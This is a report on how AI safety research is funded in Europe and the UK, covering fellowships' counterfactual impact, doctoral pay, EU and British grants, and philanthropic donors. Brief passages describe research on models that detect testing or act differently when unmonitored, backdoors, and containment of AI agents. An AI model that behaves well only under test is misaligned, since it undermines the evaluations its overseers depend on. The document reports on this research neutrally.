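Suppose MATS traced everyone in a cohort of 120 and found that 80%, or 96 people, worked in AI safety. If 65% of the cohort, or 78 people, would have entered the field without MATS, the programme's counterfactual effect would be 18 people. If 75%, or 90 people, would have entered anyway, the effect would be six people, even though the 80% figure would be the same.

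Fellows' placement rate would probably have been high even without a fellowship, because programmes deliberately choose people who are likely to succeed. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' grades for an applicant's publication record helped predict which MATS fellows would publish after the programme. The six ARENA participants who arrived with job offers are an extreme case, and a placement rate would count all six as successes.

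In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters calls this possibly the most significant finding in the report, since people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. But the answer is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it shows only that the money was not decisive for them, and the mentor might have been.

The same survey asked alumni directly about MATS's effect. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, reports in a reply to Thomas-Walters that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, counting someone with a faint doubt the same as someone who is nearly sure. Another 10% of alumni reported that MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six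 months.

Even a fellow who owes their job to a programme may not add to the number of people in the field. If Apollo Research hires a MATS graduate and would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the field is no larger. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published evidence on how often this happens. Collecting it would mean asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

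Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. Kidd has put the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents, without giving a method. If both are roughly right, the field would have to grow by about 40% to 100% in a single year to employ 80% of those graduates.

### Organisations that alumni founded

Fellows who found new organisations are a partial exception, because they create jobs instead of filling them. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2026 alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups, and that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. These initiatives include Apollo Research in London and Timaeus, which studies how a neural network's internal structure develops during training. Pivotal's alumni have founded PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai.

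Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus thinks that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

Founders know how they met their colleagues and found their first funding, so their accounts deserve more weight than a survey answer. But Hobbhahn is also a MATS mentor, and MATS chose which quotations to publish. Apollo Research had about 19 technical staff in 2025, so if Hobbhahn's account is right, that one case could matter more than a moderate change in a whole cohort's placement rate.

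### A study that could measure the effect

Thomas-Walters proposes using regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, but only those who score 71 become fellows. If the share who later work in AI safety rises smoothly with the score and then jumps at 70, the size of the jump is an estimate of the programme's effect on people near the cut-off.

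Her main outcome would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Researchers could usually find this online, so they wouldn't depend on survey responses. Programmes already hold the scores but would need applicants' consent or a documented legal justification to reuse them. She also recommends publishing the plan in advance and having someone classify the jobs without knowing who was admitted.

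Studying MATS by comparing applicants just above and just below a score cutoff would be harder than it sounds. The central score decides only which applicants the mentors see, and mentors rarely choose anyone near the cutoff, so people just above it are almost as unlikely to become fellows as people just below. A more useful comparison would be between the last applicants to receive offers and the roughly 63 on the waiting list.

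Small cohorts are another difficulty. Suppose that 80% of the 120 people with offers and 65% of the 63 on the waiting list ended up in AI safety. The margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 14 points, so data from one cohort would barely be enough to detect it. LASR Labs and Pivotal have much smaller cohorts. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programmes.

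Many rejected applicants will also have gone to another fellowship, as Clay's data suggest. The study would then measure how much better MATS is than the next-best programme. That comparison would help a donor choose between them but would understate the value of having fellowships at all.

Another objection is that a comparison at the cut-off would not measure a programme's effect on its strongest participants. The commenter who raised it has worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, and expects the best three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another reader also suggested that a few people might account for most of the impact, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side offered data. Because it compares applicants near the cut-off, the study would be better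 at showing whether a programme should expand than whether it should exist.

### How programme staff responded

Kidd's main reply is that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to change whether they get hired at all. He adds that the best applicants would take a job at AISI or Apollo Research if they could get one. Their choice of MATS suggests that it was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would otherwise have taken to find a job. Measuring that delay also requires a comparison group.

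Another reader suggested a lottery among the strongest applicants to one cohort. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that AI may reach human-level general ability within a few years. These are serious objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants, because it would not change who gets in.

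Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail several times but hadn't published the results. So better evidence may exist, but applicants and other donors can't examine it. He would welcome a capable independent evaluator, though he thinks few people know enough about AI safety to do the job. He also says MATS would have a conflict of interest if it paid for the evaluation.

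ML4Good responded by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and the full cost per outcome, and ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

MATS is working on a new impact analysis, and in September 2026 it advertised for someone to collect and analyse data on fellows' careers, at a salary of $140,000 to $185,000. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be" and sets counterfactual impact, rather than a count of outcomes, as the standard for the job.

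## How are doctorates and university groups in AI safety paid for?

Universities, national funders and the EU seem to pay for most academic work on AI safety in Europe through their general science funding. A doctoral student who studies how language models deceive people usually gets the same salary or stipend as a doctoral student in the same department who works on databases. Some groups also have money reserved for AI safety, normally on top of a general budget that pays their leader.

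Doctorates pay much less per week than the short fellowships. The minimum UK doctoral stipend is about £420 a week, little more than a third of what LASR Labs pays. But a doctorate comes with three or more years of funding and leads to a degree that most academic research posts require.

### From doctorate to group leader

A doctorate takes three or four years in the UK and often four or five on the continent, where applicants normally need a master's degree first. In much of Europe, students apply to a particular supervisor who has money for a post, rather than to a department. Someone who wants to work on alignment therefore has to find a supervisor who is interested in the subject and has a vacancy.

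The next step after a doctorate is usually a postdoc, a fixed-term research job in an established group. ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026* offers five to eight such posts, paying CHF 92,500 in the first year and CHF 97,200 in the second, and describes them as preparation for a move to industry, a start-up or a faculty position.

After that, a researcher may become an assistant professor, or lead an independent group at an institute for a fixed number of years. The employer typically pays the leader and perhaps one or two other people. The leader has to raise money for everyone else, so the number of doctoral students in a subject depends heavily on which grants its group leaders can win.

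Aalborg University's *Four PhD Positions in Natural Language Processing, AI and LLM Security* (2025) advertises posts studying the security and safety of language models, including poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. Two grants fund the posts. One is from Denmark's general research fund, for a project on detecting machine-written text, and the other is from the Novo Nordisk Foundation's programme for data scientists. Neither scheme is specific to AI safety, but the group leader has used both to create safety posts.

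### Salary or stipend

Universities in Germany, Switzerland and the Nordic countries generally employ their doctoral students. British universities mostly give them a stipend.

| Place | Status | Pay before tax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, full-time at grade E13 | Employee | €4,759 a month, rising to €5,106 after a year |
| EPFL, Lausanne | Employee | CHF 55,225 a year, rising to CHF 58,225 |
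| ETH AI Center fellowship, Zurich | Employee | CHF 73,100 a year, rising to CHF 83,500 |
| Uppsala University, Sweden | Employee | SEK 34,000 a month, rising to SEK 38,500 |
| UK, national minimum | Stipend holder | £21,805 a year, tax-free |

The German figures come from LSF Sachsen's *Entgelttabelle für Beschäftigte in den Entgeltgruppen 1 bis 15*, the public pay scale that almost all German states share. They apply to full-time contracts, but many doctoral students have part-time ones, even if they work full-time on their thesis. A 65% contract pays €3,094 a month. Computer science departments tend to offer more because they compete with companies for the same people. Lena, the hypothetical student in Munich, would earn about €57,100 in her first year on a full-time contract.

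In Switzerland, the national science foundation (SNSF) has required a salary of at least CHF 50,000 for doctoral students since January 2026. This does not affect EPFL, which already paid more, according to its *SNSF is increasing the minimum salaries for doctoral students*. EPFL's current scale is in *Salaries of Other Staff Categories*. The fellowships in ETH Zurich's *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships 2026* (2025) pay 32% more than EPFL in the first year, but there are only five to eight of them. Fellows propose their own project, so the scheme suits people who already know what they want to study. They have two supervisors from different fields, and "Safety, Reliability, and Robustness" is one of the areas they can choose.

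Doctoral students' pay in Sweden follows local agreements with the unions, such as Saco-S's *Local collective agreement on salaries for doctoral students* at Uppsala. Under the October 2025 agreement at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, students started on SEK 33,700 a month (KTH, *Doctoral student salary agreement*). Their pay rose when their supervisor judged that they had completed 30%, 50% and 80% of the degree. KTH's *Doctoral students to be paid under time-based contract* (2026) reports that about a third of students in a 2023 survey had had trouble moving up the pay steps. A year later, just over half of those in their fifth year or beyond had reached the top step, although most KTH students defend their thesis in the fifth year. Since October 2026, KTH has raised pay on a fixed schedule instead.

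UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, sets the UK minimum stipend. According to UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*, the minimum has risen by 40% in five years, from £15,609 in 2021–22. UKRI also pays the university £5,238 a year towards fees, and limits the share of its studentships that can go to international students, who now usually include people from the EU. Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* gives a London rate of £23,805 and says UKRI has been trying to match stipends to take-home pay on the national living wage.

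UK stipends are tax-free, so the gap with Germany is smaller after tax. By a rough calculation, a single person on a full-time German contract takes home about €2,900 a month, and one on a 65% contract about €2,050. The UK stipend is £1,817 a month, or around €2,100. A doctoral student in the UK therefore takes home about as much as one in Germany on a 65% contract, and considerably less than one on a full-time contract.

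Stipend holders also have less protection than employees. Since October 2025, UKRI has allowed its students up to 28 weeks of medical leave, but they cannot claim unemployment insurance if they finish their thesis before finding a job.

### The ELLIS doctoral programme

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers. Its doctoral programme lets students approach many of them at once. Applicants fill in one form, name their preferred research areas and supervisors, and provide at least two references. Supervisors then interview shortlisted applicants and make their own offers.

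A successful applicant also needs a second supervisor, normally in another European country, and spends at least six months there. Students on the industry track spend those months at a company's research laboratory in Europe, and at least half of their total time at the university.

ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process* calls its PhD programme a "meta PhD program" that does not employ students, award degrees or provide funding. The student's salary comes from the main supervisor's university or grants, and an offer may depend on the supervisor winning that money. Exceptions include scholarships supported by the trading firm G-Research and some fully funded places offered through a partnership with the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes.

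ELLIS (2026) reports that 2,111 people completed applications in the 2025–26 round, 43% more than a year earlier, and that 121 (5.7%) were admitted. The round included 231 supervisors, nearly two for every student admitted. Some supervisors may have turned out to have no funding, or found no suitable applicant.

About 22% of the new students, or 27 people, listed "robust and trustworthy machine learning" as an interest. This figure probably overstates how many will work on AI safety in the narrow sense, since the label also covers work like Lena's on medical images, and students could name several interests. ELLIS lists safety, but not alignment, among the 38 research areas in its current call. Applications for 2027 closed on 31 October 2026, and supervisors will interview applicants in January and February.

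### Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are the EU's main programme for training researchers and are open to every field. Its Doctoral Networks are groups of universities, institutes and companies that win a grant together and then advertise posts for doctoral students. Its Postdoctoral Fellowships go to individuals, who write a proposal with the institution where they want to work.

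Postdoctoral Fellowships suit alignment researchers fairly well because applicants choose both the topic and the supervisor. Applicants must have finished their doctorate within the previous eight years, and they generally cannot take a fellowship in a country where they have spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months. Lena could use one to go to Oxford or Prague after her doctorate, but not to stay in Munich.

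*Finanzmanagement in den Marie-Skłodowska-Curie-Maßnahmen* (2026), from Germany's advice centre for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, NKS MSC, lists basic monthly rates of €4,250 for doctoral students and €6,350 for postdocs. The mobility allowance adds €710 for everyone, and people with a partner or children qualify for another €660. These amounts have to cover the employer's social-security contributions as well as the employee's pay, so researchers earn less than the rates suggest.

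For a doctoral student in Germany, the EU multiplies the basic rate by 1.015 to reflect living costs, which gives €4,314, or €5,024 with the mobility allowance. After employer contributions, the gross salary is about €4,150, less than the €4,759 for a full-time German post, although the university may top up the salary.

The money always goes to the host institution, which must normally give the researcher an employment contract. The host also receives €1,600 a month per doctoral student for research, training and travel. This comes to €57,600 over three years, which has to cover conference trips, courses and any computing the network buys.

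Applications have risen much faster than budgets. In the last completed MSCA postdoctoral round, 1,610 people won fellowships, a success rate of 9.6% (European Commission, *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers*, 2026). The next round closed in September with 21,627 applications (European Commission, *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications*, 2026), the most any EU research scheme has ever received.

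The Commission then raised the budget from €399 million to €434 million, according to its *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026). At last year's cost per person, the new budget would pay for about 1,700 fellowships, so the success rate will probably still fall to around 8%.

Doctoral Networks are about as competitive, but the applicants are consortia rather than students. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) reports 1,939 proposals for a little over 150 grants. The call has a new AI strand, which The Brussels Times' *EU launches €593m doctoral call with focus on AI-driven research change* (2026) describes as extra money for projects that use AI in scientific research. A network that applied AI to chemistry would therefore fit the strand better than one that studied AI safety.

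### The Future of Life Institute's pause

Few doctoral scholarships are reserved for AI safety, and one of the best-known schemes, run by the Future of Life Institute, has stopped taking applicants. The institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, has funded doctoral students and postdocs since 2021. Its technical fellowships were for research on "existential safety", which means preventing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

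The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, and it has no timeline for a decision (*Fellowships*). The most recent deadlines were 21 November 2025 for doctoral students and 5 January 2026 for postdocs. Anyone in Europe who hopes to begin a doctorate in 2027 will probably need another source of money.

### How an ERC Starting Grant works

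An ERC Starting Grant is one of the largest grants available to a researcher who wants to build a group, providing up to €1.5 million over five years. The 2026 round was open to people two to seven years past their doctorate, with extensions for reasons such as parental leave.

Applicants propose their own project and name one institution in the EU or an associated country that will host it. A panel of scientists reads the applicant's record and a short version of the proposal. It invites the strongest candidates to an interview, and outside specialists review their full proposals. Winners can take the grant with them if they change universities, which gives them some bargaining power with their employer.

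The maximum Starting Grant of €1.5 million includes overheads of 25%, which leaves €1.2 million for research, or €240,000 a year. In Germany, a full-time doctoral student costs the employer about €75,000 a year, including social-security and pension contributions. A Starting Grant therefore pays for about three students at a time, with little left for computing. Applicants can ask for more to cover major equipment, and those moving to Europe can request up to €2 million to set up a laboratory.

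ERC (2026) reports a record 4,807 proposals for the 2026 grants, 22% more than the year before. The ERC funded 421 of them, or 8.8%, for a total of €705 million. Germany will host 89 of the winners, the UK 47, France 38 and Switzerland 36.

### What the titles of ERC projects can show

This year's list of European Research Council (ERC) grant winners has 22 projects in panel PE6, which covers computer science, and none has "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

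A few projects come close to AI safety research. Michael Hahn at Saarland University will work on reliable reasoning in language models. Ryan Cotterell at ETH Zurich will study how transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, compute and generalise. Haggai Maron at the Technion in Israel will train networks to analyse the weights and internal activity of other networks. Cotterell's and Maron's projects could well produce results that interpretability researchers use.

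Only one project on the ERC's full list clearly names AI alignment, and it is in social science. Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center will study the "politics and practices" of alignment, so his subject is the people who align AI systems and the institutions they work for.

The titles of ERC projects are weak evidence that the ERC doesn't fund alignment research, because applicants write them for a panel of computer scientists from many specialities and have good reason to use the panel's vocabulary. For example, Denmark's general research fund supports a project called "A Mechanistic Framework for Mitigating the Susceptibility of LLMs to Learning False Information". The title mentions neither safety nor alignment, but Augenstein's *PhD and postdoc positions on Explainable AI at University of Copenhagen* says that the team will develop new interpretability methods and work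 on the security of language models.

A title can also make a post sound closer to alignment research than it is. The Italian research institute AI4I advertises a *PhD in AI alignment* on checking mathematically that AI agents meet formal requirements, and asks for a background in fields such as formal methods and cybersecurity. This is relevant to safety, but many alignment researchers would call it software verification.

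The sample is also very small. Only about ten of the 22 projects are mainly about machine learning, and the others cover subjects such as cryptography, quantum computing and the theory of algorithms. If safety were as common among machine-learning projects as it is among papers at the leading machine-learning conferences (8.3%), a sample of ten would contain fewer than one safety project on average, and none about 42% of the time.

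Finally, the list contains only winners. If few alignment researchers applied, the panel had little opportunity to fund them. Someone would need to read the rejected proposals, which are confidential, to find out whether the panel is reluctant to fund alignment researchers.

### "Trustworthy" and "secure" AI

ERC and Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants let researchers choose their subject. In other parts of Horizon Europe, the European Commission publishes a call describing a problem, and consortia spanning several countries compete for funding to work on it. Groups that want this money have to fit their plans to the call, and calls on AI are often for systems that are "trustworthy", "robust" or "secure".

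The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) is a network that began in September 2022 with 26 universities, institutes and companies, led by CISPA, a German research centre for information security. It set out to prove that AI systems will keep working when inputs are unusual or hostile, to train models on data from several owners without exposing that data, and to keep people able to oversee automated decisions.

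Human oversight is also a central concern of alignment research. Robustness partly overlaps with alignment research, while data privacy hardly does. Security and alignment research differ mainly in the source of the danger they address. Security researchers usually assume an attacker who wants to steal, corrupt or trick a model. Alignment researchers also worry about a model that nobody has attacked but that has learned to pursue something its developers didn't intend. Such a model could be dangerous even if a company protected it perfectly against outsiders.

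Methods from security research can still be useful for alignment. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. Techniques for finding backdoors might also help to find a model that has learned, without anyone planting the behaviour, to act differently when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored. The EU's 2026 call on securing AI models could therefore fund work that alignment researchers would use, even if its stated purpose is security. How much of this work it funds will depend on which consortia win.

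At least one EU project, the alignAI Doctoral Network, explicitly describes its work as alignment. It is training 17 doctoral candidates to work on aligning language models with human values. Its core task is to identify the relevant values and ways to implement them, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. IEAI's *New doctoral positions announced* lists the Technical University of Munich, Eindhoven, the Technical University of Denmark and EPFL among the partners, along with the public authority that runs Copenhagen's hospitals and the media company DPG Media. These partners suggest a focus on how people use today's models, which can reasonably be called alignment but is quite different from research on whether a more capable model would deceive its testers.

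### Three groups in Tübingen

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a research centre in south-western Germany, combines general and specialised funding. It has its own staff and is separate from the ELLIS doctoral programme. The Hector Foundation, a German charity, pledged €100 million to establish it.

Three of its principal investigators work on AI safety. Jonas Geiping, who joined in October 2023, leads a group on safe and efficient machine learning. Maksym Andriushchenko joined in September 2025 and works on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Sahar Abdelnabi joined a month later, and her group studies the security of agents and how they cooperate with people and each other. All three are also independent group leaders at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Tübingen AI Center.

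Announcements about their outside funding are easy to mix up, because one of the awards is shared and the other is not.

| Source of money | Abdelnabi | Andriushchenko | Geiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator's post at the institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK government grant for two years | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| $1 million from Coefficient Giving | No | Yes | No |

The UK grant is a single joint award from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, through AISI's Alignment Project. ELLIS Institute says the grant will fully support five researchers, but does not give the amount. They will study test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which would make many safety evaluations unreliable. The team plans to release methods for measuring and reducing test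 awareness, and recipes for training test-aware models so that others can study them.

The $1 million is for Andriushchenko alone, according to the ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*. It also has a much broader purpose, supporting his research on AI safety in general.

The two awards may be similar in size. LBV, the pay office for Tübingen's state, Baden-Württemberg, publishes the same E13 pay rates as Saxony. If the five researchers on the UK grant start at that level, they will cost about €750,000 over two years, excluding computing and travel. More experienced researchers would cost more.

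Specialised funders can also support researchers sooner after their doctorates than the ERC can. Andriushchenko finished his doctorate at EPFL in 2024, too recently to qualify for the 2026 Starting Grants, which required at least two years' experience. But the UK grant lasts only two years, and a German doctorate usually takes about four. A group leader who hires a doctoral student on such a grant has to find the second half of the salary elsewhere, perhaps from the institute's own budget.

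## Who gives grants specifically for AI safety research?

The main funders that reserve money for AI safety and accept applicants from Europe are two British public bodies, AISI and ARIA, and a handful of philanthropic donors. In February 2026, AISI's Alignment Project chose 60 projects to support from a £27 million fund. The Alignment Project has since closed, and AISI has said it is unlikely to run anything similar this year. ARIA still takes applications for its Safeguarded AI programme, but only for work on cybersecurity. Philanthropic donors are more willing to pay people who have no employer. These donors' future budgets depend partly on the stock-market listings of AI companies.

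### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The government's press release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists backers including public bodies in Britain and Canada, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the AI company Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

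By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several philanthropic and venture funds had also joined. OpenAI has said that its contribution does not influence which projects receive funding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. That is slightly lower than the 8.8% for this year's ERC Starting Grants, so this alignment funding was no easier to win than grants open to every science. But most unsuccessful applicants had submitted only a short expression of interest, and 59% of shortlisted applicants won a grant.

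Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average of £450,000, or about £370,000 in cash if the total includes the AWS credits. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the whole £27 million as awarded, while the February press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, calls it "available".

At German salaries, £450,000 would employ three doctoral students for two years and leave some money for travel and overheads. That is £225,000 a year, a little less than a full ERC Starting Grant, which provides €300,000 (about £260,000) a year for five years.

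The winning projects are in eight countries, far fewer than the 42 that applied. The government did not give a figure for each country when it announced them. At least one award went to Germany, the grant that three group leaders in Tübingen share. The three projects that AISI chose to describe in detail are all led from North America, and they give an idea of how widely it defines alignment:

- LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
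- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember. Developers can make a system forget something on purpose, which an employer cannot do with a member of staff.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Theirs should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this helps them steer training towards safer ones.

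All three would fit in an economics, physics or computer science department, which is consistent with AISI's stated aim of attracting people who had never considered the subject.

### How AISI chose the projects

Applicants first sent an expression of interest. AISI researchers, called Research Sponsors, judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (whether anybody could use the results) and the team's capacity to do the work. A proposal had to pass on all five. The timetable in *The Alignment Project*, the listing on the government's grants website, allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. There were more than 800 applications, so although some must have arrived early, the sponsors cannot have spent long on most of them.

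Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the research plan and budget with a Research Sponsor's help. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsor could not sit on the final assessment panel, because someone who helped write a proposal may want it to win. Outside reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a board made the decisions.

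This system probably helps a good mathematician who knows little about alignment, because somebody at AISI explains what would be useful. It also gives AISI's staff a lot of influence over what the winning projects look like, even without a final vote.

### What the grant pays for, and who can hold it

The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, including salaries, computing, travel and a share of office and administrative costs. It does not pay for training, lobbying or equipment mainly for use after the project. Most projects should last between 6 and 24 months. AISI will pay for a doctoral student's work during the project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

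Any EU university eligible for ERC funding can apply, and applicants can have any nationality. But the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the full length of the grant. AISI says this normally limits doctoral students to being collaborators, but it makes an exception for students whose university employs them.

That exception covers many people on the continent. Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich, is an employee, so she could in principle lead a project that ended before her contract did, while a student at Oxford on a UKRI stipend could not. Lena would still have to persuade reviewers that she could run the project, and AISI warns that people without evidence of completed research are less likely to succeed.

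AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the host has reported on its progress. On a two-year grant of £450,000, the host spends nearly £19,000 each month before being reimbursed. A university can easily cover this, but a charity with four staff may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The grant also ends if the lead applicant moves to another university, because AISI's agreement is with the original one, whereas ERC winners can take their grants with them. This is a real disadvantage for early-career researchers, who may well get a better offer within two years.

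Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant, they could expect an investor to buy shares in them.

### The second round

When the government announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it said that a second round would open in the summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told applicants to expect one. By August, AISI was saying, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It still expected to offer further academic grants and directed people to its general grants page.

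A lack of money does not seem to explain this, at least for AISI as a whole. In October, the government promised AISI another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes this as funding for research, technical standards and testing AI systems. Some of it could become grants for outside researchers, but neither report mentions any. The same package includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity innovators, but that scheme is separate and has a different purpose.

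Researchers who want to continue a first-round project, or who narrowly missed out, therefore have no second round to apply to, although AISI had encouraged unsuccessful applicants to revise their proposals and try again.

### AISI's smaller grants

AISI ran two other schemes before the Alignment Project, and both have closed.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from the use of AI across society | Security and misuse of AI |
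| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Who could lead a project | People based in the UK | Universities and non-profits in any country |

Researchers from abroad could join, but not lead, a British team applying for the Systemic Safety Grants, according to Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports over 300 applications and 20 awards, a success rate of less than 7%. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to a shortlist of 82, a panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

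A few of the 20 projects are clearly technical AI safety. A team at Oxford is testing the safety of AI agents that operate a computer, and Yali Du at King's College London is studying how groups of AI agents cooperate. Others are about AI in judges' decisions, the skills of maritime workers or the privacy risks of AI in wearable devices. These subjects fit a scheme about society's resilience, but only part of the money went to the kind of researcher who applies to MATS or LASR Labs.

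The £5 million Challenge Fund was closer to AISI's own technical work. AISI's *Grants* lists attacks on AI systems and attempts to bypass their safeguards among the problems the fund was meant to address. Applicants had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, which is hard to check. AISI planned to take eight to ten weeks to decide on an application, which is quick for a government scheme. The fund closed on 1 August 2025, two days after the Alignment Project opened, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

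### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public agency that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, about twice as much as the Alignment Project. The programme has changed direction considerably since it began.

The programme grew out of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system always stays within a written specification. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to balance an electricity grid. Under the original plan, mathematicians would write a precise model of the grid and a definition of safe operation. The AI system would have to supply a proof that its proposal was safe according to that model, and a small, simple program would check the proof. People would need to trust the checker, the model and the definition, but not the AI system.

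ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning for this. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. But in late 2025 ARIA dropped the plan and moved the £18 million to mathematical tools that other people's AI models could use. It later cancelled a second round of grants for applications such as energy and supply chains.

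ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that commercial AI models improved faster than the agency expected, which made building specialised ones less useful. ARIA had also hoped that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, but it now considers that hope disproved. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* adds that international agreement to put AI behind this sort of mathematical gatekeeper has become less likely.

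These are good reasons to change a research programme. A funder that kept paying for specialised models after general ones had overtaken them would waste public money. But applicants who had planned their work around the original programme bore some of the disruption. ARIA reduced it by letting existing application projects run to their scheduled end.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a call for proposals published in May, offers £20 million in total, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds software. A team typically has two to four people and works for 10 to 15 months in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, the team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure, a separate "red team" attacks the component for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing their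 next target.

Computing takes up much of the budget. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on it in an average cycle, which would be between £1 million and £1.6 million over a whole project. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce the work needed to produce proofs. Before AI could help, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years.

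ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, on targets ranging from software for containing AI agents to code on Android phones. The work on containment software is clearly relevant to AI safety in the narrow sense, while the work on Android code is ordinary cybersecurity that uses AI.

In November 2026, ARIA was still accepting proposals from teams that build software, but had not set a date for the next review. Eight projects at £2.5 million each would use the entire £20 million budget, so there may be little left for later applicants unless ARIA adds more. An alignment researcher with no experience of formal methods would need partners who have it, and ARIA runs a website where applicants can look for them.

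The programme's earlier grants for mathematical theory went to a wider group of people. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at British universities, Filippo Bonchi at the University of Pisa, Amar Hadzihasanovic at Tallinn University of Technology, and two independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci. Several of these projects are still running.

A related ARIA programme on security for AI agents offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for 3 to 18 months (*Scaling Trust call for proposals*, 2026). The call closed in March.

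### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety, according to the news site Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer estimated that Coefficient Giving gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

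The Alignment Project's original £15 million (about $20 million) was therefore more than the largest private donor had spent on similar work in a year. Private grants may have grown since. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit funded by Coefficient Giving, runs on a $36 million grant. That is three times the 2024 estimate, although one grant can cover several years.

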